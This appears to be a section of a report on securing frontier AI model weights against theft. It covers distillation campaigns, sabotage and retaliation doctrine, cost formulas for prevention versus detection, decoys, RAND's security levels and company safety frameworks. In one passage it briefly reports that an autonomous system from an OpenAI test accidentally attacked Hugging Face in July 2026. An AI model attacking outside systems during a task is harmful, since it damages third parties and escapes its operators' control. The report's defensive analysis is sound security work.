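Distillation means training one model to imitate another's answers. It does not involve stealing weights, although American officials and companies often discuss the two together. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI of creating more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and holding over 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a single account might not have looked unusual. Anthropic said that the volume and focus of the questions across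 accounts revealed the campaigns.

OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek that month in a letter to the House select committee on China. It described networks of unauthorised resellers that hide who their customers are. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to copy the reasoning of its Gemini model in languages other than English. American agencies issued the warning that named six Chinese companies in September.

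Someone who imitates a model by querying it is easier to identify than someone who steals its weights, because the imitator has to use the developer's servers repeatedly and leaves records there. Anthropic said it had traced some accounts to specific researchers from the details of their requests. A thief who runs copied weights on their own computers leaves no such records after the copying.

Punishment is legally harder, though. The 2023 act covers trade secrets, and an answer that a developer has sent to a paying customer is unlikely to count as one. The imitator has broken the terms of service and perhaps lied about its identity. A government could argue that millions of answers together reveal something secret about the model, but a court might not agree. Computer Weekly points out that the accusers have themselves faced many claims of using other people's work without permission. Anthropic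 agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

A developer that succeeded against distillation might still fail against a company that had its stolen weights, because that company would not need accounts that the developer could trace or close.

### Retaliation and sabotage

When a thief is beyond the reach of courts and has little to fear from sanctions, a government might consider attacking the computers that run the stolen model. The best-known argument for sabotage between AI powers is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They were mainly concerned with a country that tries to dominate the others by building an AI far more capable than people. They argue that its rivals would spy on the project,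 then secretly damage its training, and as a last resort attack its data centres.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If every government expects its rivals to wreck a bid for dominance, none has much reason to make one. They think the great powers are already in something like this position, because data centres are large, expensive and hard to defend. They also want governments to protect model weights, chiefly to keep them from terrorists and other rogue groups.

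The same reasoning could extend to theft. A state would have less reason to steal a model if it expected its rival to disable any computers that ran it. Sabotage also doesn't require cooperation from the thief's courts or banks, so it could work against an intelligence agency that sanctions can't reach.

The main reply is that the comparison with nuclear weapons fails on the most important point. Researchers at RAND made a version of this objection within weeks of the paper. The threat of nuclear retaliation works because everyone would know that an attack had happened and would have a good idea who did it. Sabotaging an AI project, by contrast, requires a government to strike first, based on intelligence about how far its rival has got. The rival may not know which step will provoke an attack, and if it expects one, it can spread out or hide its computers.

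Sabotage also doesn't destroy the stolen weights. Damaging a data centre may stop the thief from using them for weeks or months, but the thief can keep a copy on a disk elsewhere. Sabotage would also do little to stop a small group that needs only one server, even if anyone could find that server.

Mistaken attribution would also be far more dangerous than it is with sanctions. Let B be the benefit of retaliating against the right party and W the harm from hitting the wrong one. Retaliation does more good than harm on average only if the government's confidence in its attribution is above

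W ÷ (W + B).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a sanction does 10 units of good if it hits the thief and 10 units of harm if it hits an innocent company. The government should then be at least 50 percent sure of the thief's identity before imposing it. If an attack on a data centre does 20 units of good but risks a military conflict worth 380 units of harm when the target is innocent, the government should be at least 95 percent sure. The real ratios of harm to good probably differ by at least this much, because a government can lift a mistaken sanction and apologise but can't undo an explosion. This calculation also overstates the case for retaliation, because it leaves out the harm done if a guilty state strikes back, which it may do as well.

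A government would rarely be 95 percent sure in the first days after a theft, when stopping the thief would do the most good. The false clues in the Olympic malware misled some analysts for a while. When Hugging Face announced in July 2026 that an autonomous system had attacked it, few people would have guessed that the attack was an accident during a test at OpenAI. If the US government had retaliated against a foreign state that week, it would have punished a country that was not responsible.

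## What follows for placing defences before, during and after the copying

Punishment usually comes too late to protect a stolen model, so a developer has to rely mostly on its own defences. It must decide how to split its security budget between preventing copying and detecting it afterwards.

### Dividing the budget

The expected-loss formula used earlier can compare the two:

Expected loss = q × L × (1 − d) × (1 − e × r).

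As before, suppose that an attempt is certain (q = 1) and that an undiscovered theft would cost 100 (L). The developer stops 30 percent of attempts in time (d) and later discovers half of the completed copies (e), which lets it avoid a tenth of the loss from each copy it discovers (r). Its expected loss is 66.5. If it raises the share of attempts it stops to 50 percent, the loss falls to 47.5. If it instead raises the share of completed copies it discovers to 90 percent, the loss falls only to 63.7, although that increase is twice as large in percentage points.

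Point for point, late detection is worth more than in-time stopping only if

r > 1 ÷ (1 − d + e),

which is about 0.83 here. Even a ransomware victim with good backups, for whom r might be 0.8, would fall just short.

The two kinds of improvement don't cost the same, however. If one more point of stopping costs k times as much as one more point of late detection, late detection is the better purchase when

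r > 1 ÷ (k × (1 − d) + e).

If stopping costs five times as much per point as late detection, r has to exceed 0.25, and if it costs ten times as much, r has to exceed 0.13. If r is 0.1, late detection would have to cost less than about a fourteenth as much per point as stopping. Some late-detection measures are probably that cheap. Keeping logs for two years instead of 90 days mostly means paying for storage, while stopping a capable state may mean rebuilding the network.

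The value of r depends on what the thief wants. In the earlier example of an intruder who copies every new version for a year, eviction after two months saved 79 percent of the loss. If eviction succeeds only 59 percent of the time, the average saving is about 47 percent, so r is 0.47. Late detection is then the better purchase once stopping the copying costs a little over twice as much per point. A developer that mainly fears a competitor can therefore justify spending heavily on finding and evicting intruders. For a model that could help with a single biological attack, r is probably close to zero, and nearly all the money should go towards preventing the first copy.

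Deterrence could also change the comparison. If raising the rate of late detection to 90 percent also discouraged about a quarter of attempts, it would reduce the loss as much as raising the rate of stopping thefts to 50 percent. Such a deterrent effect is more plausible for employees than for foreign spy agencies. Thieves may also make fewer attempts if they expect to be stopped.

The formula also treats spending on stopping theft and spending on late detection as separate, although some tools help with both. Software that reads a log as the entries arrive can help stop a copy in progress, and investigators can use the same log to trace an old theft if the developer keeps it for two years.

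### Defences before the copying

Measures that keep a thief from reaching the weights don't depend on the developer noticing the thief or reacting in time.

The simplest preventive defence is to keep fewer copies of the weights. Suppose a thief has a 1 percent chance each year of stealing any given copy, independently of the others. With five copies, the chance of losing at least one is about 5 percent a year, and with 50 it is about 39 percent. Extra copies may add even more risk than this, because a developer probably guards its main servers better than a copy that a researcher made for an experiment and forgot about.

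Reducing the number of people with access works in a similar way. In Nevo's example, cutting the number from 50 to 20 would raise the chance that all of them are trustworthy from 36 to 67 percent. RAND suggests that no more than 20 people should be able to copy the weights. Some experts it interviewed thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a reduction was unnecessary or impractical.

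Requiring two people to approve access helps only if no one can bypass the rule. RAND warns of systems that let an engineer force a change through, or read the files directly instead of using the approved tools.

Isolation limits what even an authorised person can take away. RAND describes a room where researchers can do whatever they like with the weights, but the computers have no outside connection and no electronic devices are allowed in or out. This relies on people being unable to memorise or write down much of a model. The arrangement is inconvenient, and small storage devices are hard to find in a search.

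### Defences during the copying

Once copying has begun, the developer has to stop it before it finishes. An automatic cut-off helps the developer react faster, and a limit on outgoing data slows the copying.

The developer can also delay the release of outgoing data. If it holds every large transfer for h hours before letting it leave, the condition for stopping a theft becomes

D + R < C + h.

In the earlier example of a 48-minute transfer and a team that needs four hours to react, a 24-hour hold would give the team about 20 hours to spare. The hold has to run on machines the intruder doesn't control, or the intruder can release the data. A hold is practical for backups and transfers between data centres, which engineers can plan ahead, but not for answers to customers, who won't wait a day.

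Decoys can alert the developer before the copying starts. A common kind is a fake weight file that no employee has any reason to open. In October 2024, Anthropic listed fake model weights among its planned security measures, to detect intruders with few false alarms.

If a real theft attempt occurs once in ten years and somebody opens the decoy by mistake once in five years, one in three decoy alarms is real. At the same rate of theft attempts, an alarm based on unusual traffic that gives one false warning a month is real about one time in 121. These figures assume that the thief would set off either alarm, which is doubtful for the decoy because a careful intruder may recognise it as a fake, and an insider who knows where the real weights are would have no reason to touch it. RAND notes that many experts consider decoys ineffective. Decoys are still cheap enough to be worth having, but a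 developer shouldn't rely on them.

### Defences after the copying

The most useful preparation for late detection is to keep good logs. A developer that wants to trace spies as patient as those in Mandiant's investigations should keep them for well over a year. It should also store them where an intruder who controls the system can't change or erase them.

Watermarks are also worth adding if they cost as little as Brown and colleagues found, even though they may not survive compression.

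Rehearsing the response saves time when a delay could harm the developer much more than acting quickly would. Staff should know who can destroy the key to a stolen encrypted file, which passwords to replace first and whom to warn. RAND recommends reporting severe breaches, even suspected ones, to law enforcement. This recommendation goes further than the Californian and New York laws.

### What a false alarm costs

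A developer should cut a connection if the chance that the alarm is real, p, is high enough to justify the cost. Let K be the cost of the interruption and S the loss that cutting the connection would prevent if the theft were real. Cutting it makes sense if

p > K ÷ S.

Suppose stopping the theft would save $100 million and cutting an internal link for a few hours would cost $50,000. The developer should then cut the link even if the alarm has only a 0.05 percent chance of being real.

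Stopping a public service is far more expensive. A company with sales of $20 billion a year takes in about $2.3 million an hour, so a four-hour stop could cost around $9 million. At that cost, the company should stop the service only if the alarm has at least a 9 percent chance of being real. The decoy's alarm meets that threshold, but the traffic monitor's, which has less than a 1 percent chance of being real, does not. The cost could be lower, since subscribers may not ask for refunds, or higher, if customers lose confidence and leave.

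If the model could help someone kill large numbers of people, the public might lose the equivalent of $10 billion from its theft. The required chance would then fall to about 0.09 percent, and even the traffic monitor's alarm would justify stopping the service. But the developer pays for the interruption, while other people would suffer most of the harm from a theft. A company that considers only its own losses will ignore alarms that the public would want it to act on. This is a good reason to give a regulator some say in when a developer must stop its service.

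### Who should be able to stop the service

If the security team has to wake and persuade an executive before cutting the connection, the thief may finish copying first. The developer should therefore decide in advance which alarms justify cutting it, and let the security engineer on duty do so without waiting for approval. Reopening the connection is less urgent and can require two people, in case an intruder who has taken over one employee's account tries to do it.

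Standards usually ask for two people to approve a dangerous action, but it is worth making an explicit exception for stopping a transfer. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes two-person approval for sensitive operations on the weights. It also reproduces US government guidance that organisations should consider the risks of this rule when public safety depends on an immediate response.

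Giving one engineer this power also creates risks. A disgruntled employee could shut down the service, and an attacker could set off false alarms until the staff stopped trusting real ones. The developer can limit the damage by letting one person isolate the servers that hold the weights or slow their outgoing traffic, while reserving a complete shutdown for the few most reliable alarms. It should also make clear that nobody will be punished for an honest mistake. Otherwise, the engineer on duty may wait to be certain, and the copy could be complete by then.

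RAND recommends that developers facing state hackers give their security team a veto over product and network decisions that would weaken security, even commercially important ones. The veto would help the team get safer systems built, but it doesn't settle who may disconnect the service in the middle of the night.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND sorts defences into five security levels, SL1 to SL5, according to the attackers they are meant to stop. Each level includes everything in the levels below it. RAND offers the levels as a guide rather than binding rules.

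| Level | Attackers it should stop | Monitoring | Decoys (honeypots) | Limits on outgoing data | Delay or review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A record of who accessed the weights and when | None | None | None |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Logs that nobody can edit; searches for stray copies; a response team on call at all hours | None | None | None |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Automatic alerts for unusual activity; manual checks of samples | Yes | On some research tools | Security review before sensitive actions |
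| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | An alert for any communication that doesn't fit a known pattern | Better ones, closely watched | On every connection, enforced by hardware | At least 24 hours before a change to the code that handles the weights |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | As in SL4 | As in SL4 | At most 50 gigabytes a month from an isolated network, or special devices that can't release the weights | Several people approve anything that leaves the isolated network |

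SL2 doesn't cover insiders, so a developer at that level may keep strangers out and still lose its weights to an employee. From SL3 upwards, RAND assumes that the attacker may already have some access, so it adds decoys and limits how much a researcher can take. In one arrangement, each of up to 50 researchers could send out 1 gigabyte a month. One researcher would need 75 years to take the 4-bit version of a 3.6-terabyte model, but all 50 together, or an intruder who controlled all their accounts, would need 18 months.

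The 24-hour delay at SL4, which RAND calls time-buffered review, applies to software changes, not outgoing data. It stops an intruder who has taken over several employees' computers from proposing and approving a malicious change overnight, but it would not delay one who had found a way to copy the weights through the existing software.

The hardware limit at SL4 is much stricter than it may sound. RAND suggests capping the total data sent out across all connections in a year at 5 percent of the weights' size. For a 3.6-terabyte model, that is 180 gigabytes a year, or about half a gigabyte a day. The service with 100 million users from the earlier example would reach that yearly limit in under an hour and a half.

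Splitting the service doesn't solve the problem. Even if each of the roughly 770 servers in the earlier estimate counted as a separate system with its own limit, each would exceed that limit about eightfold. A developer could meet the limit for a model it uses internally, but apparently not for one it serves to the public on this scale. This may help explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about output limits. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would not work and would severely disrupt legitimate use.

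The SL5 limit of 50 gigabytes a month is looser than 5 percent a year for a model of this size, though a developer at SL5 must also meet the SL4 limit on its connections. At that rate, a thief would need six years to take all 3.6 terabytes, but only 18 months to take the 4-bit version. RAND advises developers to assume that a usable copy is at most a tenth the size of the original, in which case a thief might need only about seven months.

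RAND gives exact times for many routine tasks. At SL3, for example, employees must install critical security updates on their own devices within two days, and guards might search the premises for intruders every hour. But RAND sets no deadline at any of the first four levels for the response team to stop a suspicious transfer. A developer could have staff on call at all hours, as SL2 requires, and still take four hours to disconnect a server.

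### What the companies have promised

Anthropic's commitments have become less tied to fixed requirements. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that in the original 2023 policy, the company promised to introduce stricter safeguards, including protection against weight theft, if a model passed a certain level of ability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, has chapters on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out the company's safety goals, and on Risk Reports, which estimate the dangers of its models. Since April, a trust that oversees the company has been able to request an outside review of these reports. Anthropic published version 3.3, the latest listed on its policy page, in May.

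The reports could show outsiders whether the company's defences are working, which a list of required measures can't do. But a goal in a roadmap is easier to postpone than a promise not to proceed without a particular safeguard.

Anthropic says its ASL-3 protections of 2025 include measures such as two-person approval and limits on outgoing data. Its plans of October 2024 went into more detail about detection. Anthropic planned to collect security logs in one place, have people check who had accessed the weights, and write step-by-step procedures for investigating alerts automatically. It called these plans non-binding but said many of the measures were already in place. The plans mention swift detection and response but give no time limit.

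The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger security for models whose abilities reach a level it calls "High". The measures include restricting access, continuously monitoring security logs and keeping staff on call day and night to respond to incidents quickly, though the framework doesn't define "quickly".

The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refer directly to RAND's levels. They recommend roughly SL2 for models that could significantly help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. A developer that followed only the recommendation for biological weapons would not need decoys, output limits or protection against insiders. That seems too weak for a model that a terrorist group might need to use only once, though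 Google may well do more than its framework recommends.

### The EU code and the SL5 proposals

The European Union's code of practice is broader. Developers who sign it must name the attackers they intend to stop, who must include at least insiders, and outsiders who don't work for a state. The code's security objectives include preventing unauthorised access to networks, protecting stored weights, restricting the software that can read them, reducing the risk from insiders and having people outside the company test the defences. Signatories must also install tools that detect intrusions and have a security team handle breaches promptly. They have five days to report a breach to the AI Office, and in that time a thief with a fast connection could copy the weights more than a hundred times.

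The most demanding proposals come from the SL5 Task Force, which brings together AI companies, security researchers, chip makers and data-centre operators, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* has since proposed a national effort to reach it.

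The draft standard that Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026 assumes attackers with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, years of time and up to $1 billion. Under the draft, the weights stay in "Weight Enclaves", isolated groups of machines inside a larger network that has no connection to the internet. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so a thief can't take the weights in a useful amount of time "even if attempts go undetected". Monitoring and response are additional protections in case something else goes wrong.

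Limiting how fast data can leave the enclave largely removes the need to react quickly. If the thief needs 20 years to copy a model, it hardly matters whether the security team responds in four minutes or four hours. But the limit has to be low enough, and Thiergart and colleagues have not yet proposed a figure. This protection also assumes that the model is much larger than the results people need from it. To keep those results small, the developer could remove the model's reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave.

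The isolation would be expensive. The draft is intended mainly for companies close to automating their own AI research, which may gain more from using a model internally than from selling access to it. A company that trains one model in several cities might have to carry data between them on encrypted drives, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training this way may not be feasible. Thieves could also steal the drives in transit, but they would need the keys to read them.

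The draft sets response times for alarms about physical intruders: 5 minutes if secret material is out in the open, and 15 if it is locked away. Its rules on preventing exfiltration set no response time for alarms about outgoing data. This is reasonable for a developer that keeps to the hardware limit, but for one that serves customers over fast connections, the response time determines whether monitoring can stop a theft.

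A useful standard could derive that number from the time a thief would need to get the smallest usable copy out by the developer's fastest route. For the quarter-size copy in the earlier example, that time ranged from 12 minutes to nine days, depending on the route.

The developer could test whether it meets the deadline by trying to send out a dummy file the same size as the weights and timing how long its defences take to stop it. At SL4, RAND recommends software that keeps trying to get out of the protected system and a team that tries to smuggle data out by hand. Thiergart and colleagues also include such tests but let each developer decide how often to run them. Neither asks the developer to show that it can stop a transfer before the copy is complete.
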